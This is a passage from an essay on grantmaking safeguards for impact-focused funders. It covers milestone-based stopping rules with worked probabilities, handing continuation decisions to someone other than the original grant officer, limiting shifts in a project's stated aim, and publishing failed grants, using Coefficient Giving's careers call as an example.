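The obvious objection is that they will end slow projects just before they succeed. Suppose each project faces a milestone every year for three years. A real project meets each one with probability 0.90 and an empty one with probability 0.50, independently each time. If the funder starts with the model's 100 projects, the result depends on how many misses it forgives:

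| Rule | Real projects left after three years | Empty projects left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after one miss | 14.6 | 10 |
| Stop after two misses | 19.4 | 40 |

If a funder forgives one missed milestone, it keeps about five more projects that have a real impact and 30 more that have none. A funder with plenty of money might accept that, particularly for work on norms, but a small donor probably should not. In either case, the milestone should be something a good team can control, such as drafting a bill rather than passing it.

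Someone also has to apply the condition. Dunegan studied a working organisation to test whether it helps if someone other than the original decision-maker decides whether a project continues, and found support for this only in some circumstances. The new person may know less about the project, so the grant officer who approved it should still give evidence.

### Limiting how often the aim can change

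A project that has failed to influence legislators may say that its real benefit was training young researchers, and a year later that it was changing the public debate. If an empty project has a 20 per cent chance of passing a test of any one benefit, its chance of passing at least one of three independent tests is

1 − 0.80³ ≈ 49 per cent

Changing its aim twice therefore helps an empty project about as much as learning to imitate the safeguard.

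A funder could allow one change of main aim per grant and treat any further change as a new application. But a strict limit would penalise teams that change aims because of what they have learned, and the entrepreneurs who did well in the Italian and British trials often changed direction. The funder can reduce this problem by letting a team adopt a new aim whenever it has a good reason, while counting only later results towards that aim and recording the old one as missed.

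### Publishing failures

Funders that publish only their successes leave other donors to repeat their mistakes. Coefficient Giving has named some of its disappointing grants and, in its account of the careers call, admitted to some poor forecasts. It had estimated a 25 per cent chance of receiving more than 40 applications and received 474. It had expected to award about $5 million and awarded about $13 million. These errors are easy to admit because they mean the field had more good applicants than the funder expected. It would be more useful to publish, in two or three years, how many of the 28 grants missed their targets.

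Publishing failures can hurt people who took a sensible risk. Other donors may avoid a team whose grant failed, and teams that expect this will hide their problems from the funder too. Some work with governments has to stay confidential. A funder could wait a year before publishing, leave out names where necessary, and begin with its own mistakes, such as a grant it made too small or a warning it ignored. It should also say which failed grants it would fund again, since a grant can fail even when the decision to make it was sound.

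A funder that reviews only its failed grants will see how much it spent on projects that used diffuse impact as an excuse. To find real impact that it failed to fund, it has to look at the applicants it refused. Coefficient Giving expects to fund at most 44 of the 474 applicants to its careers call, so it would refuse about 430. In 2028, it could briefly survey them to find out how many went ahead with other people's money, and compare what those applicants achieved with the record of the projects it chose.
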